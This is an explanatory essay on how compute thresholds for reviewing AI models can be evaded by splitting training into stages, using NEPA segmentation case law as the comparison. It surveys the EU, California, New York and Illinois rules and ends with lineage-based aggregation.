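# Segmentation and threshold evasion in triggers for AI model review

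## Review triggers, training compute and how a project can be split

A review trigger is the event or measurement that makes a review mandatory. Some rules use an event, such as an application for a building permit, while others use a number, called the threshold. Laws on advanced AI rely mostly on thresholds. A developer that uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model, commonly 10^26 operations, must then report on the model or assess it.

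A numeric trigger compares a quantity with a threshold, but someone has to decide whether that quantity covers one training run, one model, one company or one year. If the developer decides, a project of size C can stay within a threshold T by being split into n equal parts, provided C/n does not exceed T, without any change to the finished work. US environmental lawyers call this segmentation, the division of one project into parts so that each escapes review or gets a lighter one. Financial law addresses a similar practice. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits a deposit to stay below that sum commits the offense of structuring, even if the money was legally obtained.

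The usual remedy is an aggregation rule, which states which runs, models or companies a regulator counts together before applying the threshold. Deciding what to include is hard, because a narrow rule still lets developers split a project to stay under the threshold, while a broad one counts unrelated work.

### NEPA and the road in three pieces

American courts have dealt with project splitting since the 1970s under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). NEPA applies to federal actions, which include projects that a federal agency carries out itself and many that it funds or permits. If the agency does not know whether an action will significantly affect the environment, it writes a fairly short environmental assessment to find out. If it expects no significant effect, it records a finding of no significant impact and goes ahead. Otherwise, it must prepare an environmental impact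 statement, a full public study of the effects and the alternatives, before it decides. Routine categories of action need neither document. NEPA requires the agency to consider the consequences before it acts, but not to choose the least harmful option.

Suppose a highway department wants to build a thirty-mile road with federal money, and the middle ten miles cross a wetland. It presents the road as three ten-mile projects. The assessments of the western and eastern pieces each find some lost farmland but no significant impact, and contractors build both. When the middle piece comes up for review, finished roads lead toward the wetland from both sides, and a route around it is no longer practical. The split has kept anyone from adding up the small effects, and it has also committed the department to the most damaging part of the project before anyone studied it. Courts respond by asking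 whether the pieces are connected actions (so closely related that the agency must review them together), whether a piece has independent utility (it would be worth building even if the others never were) and whether it has logical termini (sensible end points).

### How developers make a large model

Three sections of road laid end to end make a highway, but three unrelated models, each trained with a third of the computation, do not make one large model. A developer gains from splitting a project only if something carries over from one part to the next, which can happen at several points in ordinary model development.

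Development starts with pretraining. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed architecture. The developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly at each step so it gets better at predicting what comes next. The biggest runs use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

A developer can save a model's weights at any point and resume training later. Continued pretraining is further training of an existing model on broad, general data, using the same method as before. The second run can look like a new, smaller project on paper, but the resulting model benefits from both runs.

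Fine-tuning also trains an existing model further, usually with much less computation and on narrower data, such as sample answers in the style the developer wants or a collection of medical text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training process shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, found that fine-tuning typically took around 1 percent of pretraining computation, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Those figures predate reasoning models, which developers train with far more reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study of the same title for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, noted that DeepSeek, in China,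 was the only company making such models to have published details of its training methods and how it allocated its computation.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This transfers capability without transferring the weights. The student's training run can be small because most of the compute went into training the teacher, so a count of the student's run alone omits that compute.

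Developers now tend to release model families as a series of versions, each made from an earlier one by some mixture of these steps. Erben and colleagues cite OpenAI's models as a family in which frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. A model's lineage is the record of which earlier models the developer built it from, and how. Without that record, a regulator cannot add up the computation behind the model. The baseline is the earlier model against which someone measures a change. If the baseline is always the previous version, every change looks small.

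If a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, continues pretraining with another 3 × 10^25 and finishes with 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, no single stage reaches 10^26, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26. This total is called cumulative compute, the sum of all computation that a rule attributes to a model across every stage of its development.

### FLOP, and why laws count them

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would keep roughly ten thousand such chips busy for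 a year. This is only an indication of scale, because real runs fall short of the rated speed and newer chips are much faster.

Legislators care about what a model can do and how much harm it could cause. Compute, the amount of computation, is used to estimate both because of scaling laws, the observed regularity that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with better performance on useful tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will come to depend on it. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

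Supporters of training compute as a review trigger acknowledge its limits but favor it, mostly for practical reasons. Compute is a single number that a developer can easily work out from the model's design or from records of chip use. A company can also estimate it before training starts, because it has to budget a large run in advance, whereas nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. Cloud providers and other outsiders can check how much computing took place without seeing the design or the data. Compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold excludes small firms and university groups. On Heim and Koessler's 2024 assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in chip rental and a run of 10^25 about $7 million, not counting staff and earlier experiments.

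Their remaining reason is that compute is hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less of it, with the same architecture and algorithm, gets a weaker and therefore less risky model. This argument works only if the law counts all the compute that contributes to a model. Otherwise, a developer can use just as much compute in parts that the rule counts separately, since the weights or the teacher's outputs carry the gains from one part to the next. The summary of the 2025 study, which Heim also co-wrote, lists four advantages of compute, but not resistance to circumvention.

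Heim and Koessler would use compute thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and would base the precautions required of developers on capability tests. Erben and colleagues would use the thresholds only to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models.

### The thresholds

These are the main numbers that legislators and governments have adopted or proposed, with their status in late 2026.

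| Instrument | Threshold | Dates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute: presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk | Duties apply from 2 August 2025 | In force; Commission enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines under the AI Act | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text: indicative sign of a general-purpose model | Issued July 2025 | In use; not legally binding |
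| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Enacted 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Signed 6 July 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
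| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Signed 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million; or fine-tuning of such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million | Passed August 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Training cost above $100 million at US cloud prices, and at least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Pending in the House |

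The three state laws share one definition almost word for word. It appears in AGORA's unofficial copy of the California text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending bill that replaced New York's original text; and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Senate-engrossed version of the Illinois bill. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three acts as signed, confirms the number for Illinois. All three texts count integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer gains nothing by switching number formats. They also add later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original training run, so they would cover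 the developer in the example above.

The texts differ slightly on when the duty begins to apply. In California and New York, a "frontier developer" includes a person who has started training and intends to pass 10^26 operations, so the definition can cover a developer before it reaches that threshold. The engrossed Illinois text doesn't mention intention. A drafter worried about chains of training runs would want to include that language.

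The EU uses two training-compute thresholds. According to the European Commission, 10^23 FLOP is what developers typically use to train a model with one billion parameters, and it helps identify general-purpose models. The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, marks the small upper tier of models with systemic risk. Crowell & Moring's comparison conflates the two thresholds. The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier because its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, so a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still face the full duties.

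All of these thresholds can change. The Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology requires it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider how easily developers can tell in advance whether the act covers them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The bill in the table's last row, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), sets its threshold in dollars, while the others use operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Because chips keep getting cheaper, a fixed sum buys larger and larger runs.

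### What crossing a threshold requires

The AI laws in the table that are in force, or due to take effect in January 2027, require notification, documentation, publication and, in Illinois, audits. None requires a NEPA-style review, in which a public authority must complete a study of a project before the project can go ahead.

In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. Meanwhile, the provider must itself evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page does not list an application for permission among the documents a provider must submit.

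California's act takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. No official has to read any of these documents before the model is released. The compute threshold still matters, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations needs no transparency report, and the act only encourages frontier developers to report safety incidents involving such a model.

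New York repeats these duties and adds a requirement that resembles a permit. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, but contains no information about the model. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the amendment to negotiations between the governor and legislators. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, under an act that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first to mandate independent safety audits. Under the engrossed text, the auditor assesses the developer's compliance with the act over the year, and the developer does not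 have to wait for the result before releasing a model.

The two abandoned instruments required more before release. Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned training above its threshold and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It did not give the government power to withhold approval. California's SB 1047 would have required a written safety protocol before training and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with developers assessing that risk themselves. Governor Newsom's veto led SB 1047's sponsor to return with the bill that became SB 53, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

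Federal policy has since moved toward government testing, which is so far voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, drops compute as a trigger and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) set the threshold through classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Bills in Congress go further. The FRONTIER Act would combine independent audits with authority for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend development or deployment that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects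 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, is the proposal closest to NEPA's order of events. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with one possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline. The Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models. The bill also calls for a new review before deployment after "substantial modifications", so the regulations would have to settle whether several small modifications, made one after another, add up to a substantial one.

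## How courts decide whether a project has been split

NEPA leaves open where one federal action ends and the next begins. Judges decided this case by case, and in 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, issued regulations listing the kinds of action an agency had to consider together. CEQ withdrew those regulations in 2025, and the decisions that relied on them have since lost some force. Those decisions are still the fullest account in American law of how to tell one project from several.

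Under NEPA, the agency decides what its review covers, though developers can influence that choice through how they file their applications. Opponents who think the agency has accepted a split project can sue it. The judge then asks whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious". A decision fails this test if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence or gave no rational explanation. The judge normally looks only at what the agency had in its files when it decided, and will not accept reasons its lawyers think of later.

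### The tests in order

Judges did not follow a fixed sequence, but the questions they asked fit together as a procedure.

It makes sense to check first whether there is a second federal action. A private project that needs no federal decision cannot be a connected action, even if it is useful to a project that does. In *Hammond v. Norton*, a 2005 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, opponents of a fuel pipeline to Salt Lake City wanted the review to include another company's pipeline expansion, which could have supplied it. The judge refused because the expansion appeared to be entirely private. An agency also does not have to review a project that nobody has proposed yet.

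If there is a second federal proposal, the next question is whether the two are connected. Under CEQ's regulation, 40 CFR 1508.25(a)(1), actions were connected if they met any one of these conditions:

- They "automatically trigger other actions which may require environmental impact statements". An agency that approves a reservoir over an existing highway, for example, has in effect also approved moving the highway.
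- They "cannot or will not proceed unless other actions are taken previously or simultaneously". A timber sale in a valley without roads cannot go ahead until someone builds a road.
- They are "interdependent parts of a larger action", and that larger action is what justifies them. A stretch of pipeline with no outlet of its own is an example.

Dependence can run in only one direction. The timber sale needs the road, but the road might be worth building without the sale if it also linked two towns.

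Actions that were not connected could still belong in one study under two looser headings, cumulative actions and similar actions. Cumulative actions were proposals whose combined impacts were significant. This heading had roots in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), where the Supreme Court held that an agency must consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and will have a combined effect on a region. Similar actions were proposals with something in common, such as their timing or location, that made a joint study sensible. Agencies had more freedom with these. The judge in *Hammond* read the regulation to mean that an agency could choose to study similar actions together, and should do so when a joint statement was the best way to assess them.

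Cumulative actions are easy to confuse with cumulative impacts. An agency that finds two actions cumulative reviews both in one document. A cumulative impacts analysis leaves each project in its own document but requires the agency to include other projects' effects on the same area. The agency identifies the area, estimates the project's effects there, lists the other past, present and foreseeable projects, estimates their effects, and works out the total. A court can therefore address a split project by requiring this analysis, without ordering the agency to join the parts.

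Courts developed another list of factors in highway and transit cases. In *Taxpayers Watchdog v. Stanley* (1987), a dispute over a subway, the federal appeals court in Washington allowed an agency to review one segment alone because it had logical termini and substantial independent utility, and did not "foreclose the opportunity to consider alternatives" or "irretrievably commit federal funds for closely related projects". The court took these factors from an earlier highway case.

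A city or a major junction can serve as a logical terminus. A federal highway rule, 23 CFR 771.111(f), described a project with independent utility as one that is usable and a reasonable way to spend the money even if nobody improves any other road in the area. The remaining factors concern how a decision on one part affects decisions on the others. In the thirty-mile road example, finishing the outer sections rules out a route around the wetland. Funds are irretrievably committed when an agency spends money on the first part that it can recover only by building the next.

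The regulation and the four factors overlap, and lawyers often argued from whichever suited them. The D.C. Circuit objected to this in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), where the agency relied on the *Taxpayers Watchdog* factors and never cited the regulation. The court said that the regulation governed the scope of a review, and found that the agency lost under the factors as well.

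### Parts that need each other

*Thomas v. Peterson*, a 1985 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states, is the standard example of two actions that are useless without each other. The Forest Service planned a gravel road in Idaho's Nez Perce National Forest so that loggers could reach the timber. It assessed the road, found no significant environmental impact and approved it, then assessed the timber sales separately. Landowners, outfitters and conservation groups sued.

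The court held that the road and the sales were connected actions. Loggers could not carry out the sales without the road, and the Forest Service would not have built the road without the sales. The Forest Service argued that the sales were still too uncertain to study, but the judges answered that if the sales were certain enough to justify building the road, they were certain enough to study along with it. The judges were also concerned that once the road existed, nobody would have to count its cost against the timber, so a sale that would have looked like a poor bargain at the start would become attractive. The court required the Forest Service to prepare an impact statement on the combined effects before deciding whether to approve the road.

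Under *Thomas*, an agency that counts a later part of a project as a reason to approve the first part should also count the later part's harms.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, failed a similar check in *Delaware Riverkeeper*. Tennessee Gas owned a line that carried gas from western Pennsylvania toward New Jersey. Its eastern leg ran nearly 200 miles and was almost entirely 24-inch pipe from the 1950s. Between 2010 and 2013 the company laid 30-inch pipe alongside it under four separate applications. One covered about 130 miles in eight sections. The others, of 6.8, 40 and 7.9 miles, filled the gaps.

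The lawsuit concerned the 40-mile Northeast Project application. FERC assessed the project on its own, found no significant impact and approved it in May 2012. During that review, the 130-mile project was under construction, and each of the smaller applications was pending at FERC for about six months. The opponents said that the Northeast Project had cleared 265 acres of forest, and that the four projects together had permanently deforested 628 acres.

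FERC could not explain why one project stopped and another started where they did. Its lawyers argued that its choice of endpoints was lawful if "one terminus is no more logical than another". The judges said that, by that reasoning, FERC could have approved the pipeline in one-foot sections.

FERC's argument about independent utility was more serious. Tennessee Gas had signed up customers for the extra capacity from each project, so FERC regarded each as a separate business with its own demand. The court agreed that a project's financial viability on its own could be important evidence. But FERC required every pipeline company to find customers before expanding, so a company could have produced such contracts even for a hundred yards of pipe. The Northeast Project also had no customers specific to it, because all the gas entered at one end of the eastern leg and left beyond the other.

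The company's pricing also counted against it. Tennessee Gas had asked FERC to let it combine the costs of the Northeast Project with those of the 130-mile project, arguing that the earlier, more expensive work had made the later work cheap. The capacity figures in the opinion also suggest that the projects depended on each other. The 130-mile project added 350,000 dekatherms of gas a day, while the Northeast Project, with 40 miles of pipe and some extra compression, added 636,000. That is about six times as much per mile, because each new section of pipe also makes the existing ones more productive. The court concluded that the Northeast Project might well have utility, but that its utility was "plainly" not independent.

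The timing of the projects reinforced the result, and the judges said it was important. If the 130-mile project had gone into service ten years before FERC considered the Northeast Project, they would have read the gap as a sign that each was worth having alone. Judge Silberman wrote that he joined the opinion because of this emphasis on timing. A developer could exploit this by waiting between stages. But waiting has real drawbacks for the developer, and a company that runs the first stage for a decade without the second has given good evidence that the first did not need it. The court did not say how many years would be enough.

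### Parts that can stand alone

Agencies that won in court had often split what looked like one project on a map. For example, Aiken, South Carolina, had a ring of roads with a gap in it. A 1989 plan for the city recommended closing the gap with a new road, the Eastern Connector, and widening Pine Log Road, which met the gap at one end. The state transportation department assessed the Eastern Connector first and Pine Log Road later, and found no significant impact for either. The federal highway agency approved the Eastern Connector in July 1995 and the Pine Log Road widening in September 1996. Nancy Wilds, who owned property nearby, sued, arguing that both projects were part of the larger ring.

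The Fourth Circuit's *Wilds v. South Carolina Department of Transportation* (2001) upheld separate reviews for the widening of Pine Log Road and the construction of the Eastern Connector, even though the plans for both came from one document, the roads would physically join, and the department had adjusted the end of Pine Log Road to meet the Connector. The judges called it self-evident that drivers on Pine Log Road would benefit from the widening whether or not anyone built the Connector. The Connector would relieve an existing road that carried between 10,100 and 16,400 vehicles a day, above the desired volume of 7,800. Each road was therefore useful on its own, unlike part of the pipeline's eastern leg, because Tennessee Gas's customers could not take gas out halfway along it.

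*Coalition on Sensible Transportation v. Dole* (1987) explains why courts do not treat every useful connection between projects as dependence. The court accepted a narrower review for the widening of about sixteen miles of Interstate 270 near Washington, D.C. It reasoned that each part of a road network makes the other parts more useful, and if that were enough to join projects, no road project could have independent utility. The court also gave less weight to logical termini. About 45 percent of the road's traffic neither began nor ended at the Washington Beltway, so the Beltway was no more logical an endpoint than the junction the agency had chosen.

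An agency can easily pass the independent utility test because almost any road improvement does some good alone. The *Dole* court asked whether the part would serve a significant purpose without the related project. That is a fairly low bar, and it doesn't account for the harm the parts do together. A court relying on this test can approve ten separately useful projects whose total damage is large. CEQ used cumulative impacts analysis to address this problem.

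In *Taxpayers Watchdog*, planners had abandoned a large subway project and kept a shorter line. The court let the agency review that line without studying possible extensions, because the later phases were no longer planned and the line could run without them.

The agencies that lost had approved parts that made sense only because of other parts already under way or pending before the agency. The agencies that won could show that one part alone would benefit users, or that a later stage was no longer planned. Neither a shared master plan nor a physical connection between the parts decided the outcome.

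### Whether intent to evade matters

*Hammond* comes closest to isolating the effect of intent, because nobody disputed why the companies wanted separate reviews. The Williams and Equilon pipeline companies formed a joint venture in February 1999 to carry fuel from Odessa, Texas, to Salt Lake City. Equilon was to develop the southern part, as far as Bloomfield, New Mexico, and Williams the remaining 480 miles. The companies needed permission from the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) to cross federal land. They asked it to review the two parts separately because they expected a finding of no significant impact for the southern one.

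BLM decided in February 2000 to study the whole line in a single statement. The companies had warned that they would dissolve the venture if BLM did so, and they dissolved it in March. Williams filed a new application for the northern part alone and said it would no longer rely on Equilon for fuel. BLM then reviewed the northern line without the southern one, and its parent agency, the Interior Department, approved the northern line in October 2001.

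The judge accepted that the partners had deliberately split the project to get around NEPA, but he did not decide the case on that ground. He reasoned that if the breakup was only a formality, BLM probably had to review the two lines together. If the breakup had really changed the project so that the northern line could run without the southern one, BLM could review them separately, whatever the companies had intended. The outcome therefore depended on whether Williams could get fuel at Bloomfield from another source.

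BLM had poor evidence that the lines were independent. Williams named two local suppliers, Holly and Giant, but both told BLM that they had no agreement with Williams, and Williams admitted in September 2000 that it had signed no supply contracts. The Environmental Protection Agency asked for documents showing that the lines were independent. BLM's final statement, in June 2001, still repeated that Giant would supply the pipeline. A month later Williams reported a letter of intent from one supplier, but it came too late to count because BLM had already settled the scope of its review.

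The companies' intent mattered indirectly, by limiting how far BLM could rely on their claims. An agency may normally rely on what an applicant tells it, but must check when it has good reason for doubt. The judge held that the companies' open wish to avoid a joint review was such a reason, and so were the suppliers' denials. BLM should have asked for proof, and its finding of independent utility was arbitrary without it. The judge rejected the separate accusation that BLM itself had acted in bad faith.

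Tennessee Gas said that when it started work in 2010 it did not know it would end up replacing the whole eastern leg. The D.C. Circuit accepted that this might be true but still ruled against FERC, because the links between the four projects were plain by the time FERC was reviewing the Northeast Project. NEPA differs here from the law on structuring bank deposits, which depends on the customer's purpose.

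A test that ignores motive is easier to apply because nobody has to find evidence of it. It also lets a developer openly reorganize a project to avoid review, as long as the reorganization is real.

### What a successful claim achieves

A challenger who wins a segmentation case usually gets another review document. In *Hammond* the judge sent the matter back for a supplementary statement only on whether the two pipelines were connected. BLM could reach the same conclusion again if it found reasonably certain fuel supplies or comparable proof. By then the companies' split had partly succeeded. BLM's New Mexico office had ordered a full impact statement for the southern line, which the companies had hoped to avoid, but each line could now proceed on its own schedule, and a lawsuit over one did not hold up the other.

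The court ruled in *Delaware Riverkeeper* in June 2014, after Tennessee Gas had built the pipeline. Judge Brown agreed that FERC had to study the projects' combined effects. She would not have ruled on segmentation, because several of the projects were complete and the only practical result could be a better cumulative impacts analysis. Judge Silberman joined the main opinion but thought she had a good point that cumulative impacts were the stronger ground. A trigger that applies before work begins avoids some of this difficulty, but only if someone recognizes in time that the parts are connected. FERC argued that the opponents should have complained during the review of the 130-mile project, when, by their own accounts, neither the company nor FERC knew that the later projects were coming.

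These decisions do not show how often segmentation claims succeed. Challengers won in *Thomas*, *Hammond* and *Delaware Riverkeeper* and lost in *Wilds*, *Taxpayers Watchdog* and *Dole*, but lawyers cite these cases because they explain the tests, so the six are not a representative sample of all claims. The lenient standard of review favors agencies. The Supreme Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger, according to the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an essay that welcomes the Court's latest decision for an agency. That record covers all kinds of NEPA disputes, and most segmentation claims end in lower courts, so it is weak evidence of how often they succeed there.

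### The law since 2025

Two changes in 2025 weakened the legal basis for these tests. President Trump revoked the executive order under which CEQ had issued its regulations, and on 25 February CEQ published a rule withdrawing all of them. Kranz and Perls (2025) report in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, a Harvard analysis, that each agency now follows its own NEPA procedures, some of them decades old. CEQ told agencies to update these within a year, model them on its 2020 regulations, and avoid the concept of cumulative impacts.

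The 2020 regulations kept the three conditions for connected actions but dropped cumulative and similar actions as separate categories. An agency that copies them will still have to review projects together if they depend on each other, but will have no written duty to do so merely because their damage adds up. Several departments, including Interior, Energy and Agriculture, began issuing new procedures in mid-2025. Anyone with a segmentation claim now has to start from the current procedures of the agency concerned, because no single regulation applies to all agencies. Some agencies had their own rules against splitting before CEQ withdrew its regulations. Kranz and Perls cite the highway rule on logical termini and independent utility as an example.

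The other change came in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which the Supreme Court decided 8–0 on 29 May 2025. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, studied the line itself and approved it. A lower court overturned the approval because the Board had not analyzed the extra oil drilling that the railway would encourage or the refining of that oil on the Gulf Coast.

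The Supreme Court (2025) reversed that ruling and criticized courts for taking on "an aggressive role in policing agency compliance with NEPA". It held that the Board did not have to study drilling and refining, because they were separate projects that the Board had no power to regulate. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board could not reject the railway over harm from the oil it would carry.

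*Seven County* was not a segmentation case, because nobody claimed that the Board had split a single project into the railway, the wells and the refineries. The dispute was about the effects of other people's projects, while a segmentation claim is about the size of the project itself. Kranz and Perls warn that the decision may make this distinction less clear, since an agency that has split a project can call the missing pieces "separate projects" and cite the Supreme Court. Under the ruling, judges decide for themselves whether an agency has authority over another project, because that is a question of law. They must defer to the agency on how far a project extends and whether another is separate in time and place, because those are factual questions.

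The Court left room for the older doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh acknowledged in the majority opinion that neighboring projects built around the same time can be so closely connected that they count as one, such as a ski resort and the housing next door. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) calls the ruling "atextual" and driven by policy, and identifies this passage as a potentially significant limit on it. The exception applies only if the agency has authority over the combined project.

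Courts would probably treat the older cases differently under this approach. *Thomas* fits the exception well because the Forest Service controlled both the road and the timber sales, and planned one for the sake of the other. The four pipeline projects in *Delaware Riverkeeper* also had one owner, one regulator and overlapping dates. But FERC had called each a stand-alone project, and a judge today would have to give that description more weight than the D.C. Circuit did in 2014. The 2014 judges also relied on the text of a regulation that no longer exists. An agency would now have a good chance of winning if it recorded a plausible reason for dividing the work as it did, which FERC did not do.

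*Hammond* depends less on the withdrawn regulation, because BLM's main failure was having no evidence for its finding. Kranz and Perls point out that *Seven County* does not overrule the precedents that require judges to make a "searching and careful" check on whether an agency took a hard look at the effects. Courts defer to an agency's judgment about facts, but that deference is harder to justify when the applicant itself has disowned the fact. *Kleppe* also remains good law, at least formally, because the Supreme Court decided it two years before CEQ's regulations existed.

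The justices assumed that drilling and refining would need approval from other government bodies, so leaving them out of the railway study would do little harm. Kranz and Perls object that if Congress or the agencies exempt more projects from review, nobody may study the parts left out. The Interior Department soon used the ruling. In June 2025, in its impact statement for the expansion of the Bull Mountains coal mine in Montana, it wrote that the law did not require it to analyze the burning of the coal, over which it had no control.

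Lower courts will have to decide how much deference an agency gets when opponents claim it has split a single project that falls within its own authority. The title of Law360's *Seven County's Legacy Still Unwritten A Year Later* suggests that they had not settled the wider effects of the *Seven County* ruling by mid-2026.

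## Deciding what counts as one AI project

A drafter has to decide what gets reviewed before deciding which pieces of work to add together. It could be a training run, a released model, a lineage of models or the company that develops them. This choice can determine whether the work exceeds the threshold.

In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer's three stages of training add up to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the company saves a working model after each stage, then uses the last one to train a smaller fourth model.

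| Model | How the company makes it | New compute | Total with its predecessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pretraining from scratch | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| B | Continued pretraining of A | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| C | Reinforcement learning on B | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| D | Training a small student on C's outputs | 8 × 10^24 | 1.18 × 10^26 |

The last column is a simple sum. Rules differ on whether a student should carry its teacher's compute.

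### A run or a release

A training run is the easiest unit to administer. It occupies a known set of chips and has a starting date, so a duty to notify can apply before the work begins. But a rule about single runs would not cover any of the four models, because the largest run used 6 × 10^25 operations. The company can avoid such a rule without concealing anything, by stopping a run, saving the weights and starting again. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that runs routinely fail partway and restart from a saved checkpoint. A regulator therefore could not treat a pause as a sign of evasion. Erben and colleagues expect the idea of a discrete training run to become more ambiguous as companies train in many stages or continuously.

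A released model suits a rule about harm better, since customers and attackers can use it and the release gives the regulator a date. But the company chooses which model to release. If it keeps C for internal use and releases only D, a rule that applies at release and covers only that model's own training would count 8 × 10^24 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) narrow this gap by treating a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. A regulator could argue that producing D's training data is such a process, though the Commission gives no example like it.

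Companies can also run small models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one full-size model just because each took less compute to train. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines frontier AI to include both models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art on broad benchmarks. This definition could cover a group of small models, but nobody can measure a system's performance before it exists.

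It is also hard to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a strict definition would be unworkable because it would require fresh disclosures after every minor adjustment, while a looser one could easily miss the changes that matter. The American state laws avoid part of this problem because their count includes later modifications, so they are partly lineage rules and would cover C. D would probably escape, because a student is a separate set of weights and not a modification of its teacher. New York's act originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision, according to Maldonado's comment for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

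### The lineage, and the Commission's lifecycle

A lineage rule counts the compute used to train earlier models toward the total for any model built from them. This fits how companies build models, and stopping and restarting training no longer helps them stay below the threshold.

The European Commission's guidelines read the word "model" broadly, because techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to say where one model ends. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the "large pre-training run", the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds its general capabilities. Anything the provider does to the model after that, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether before or after release.

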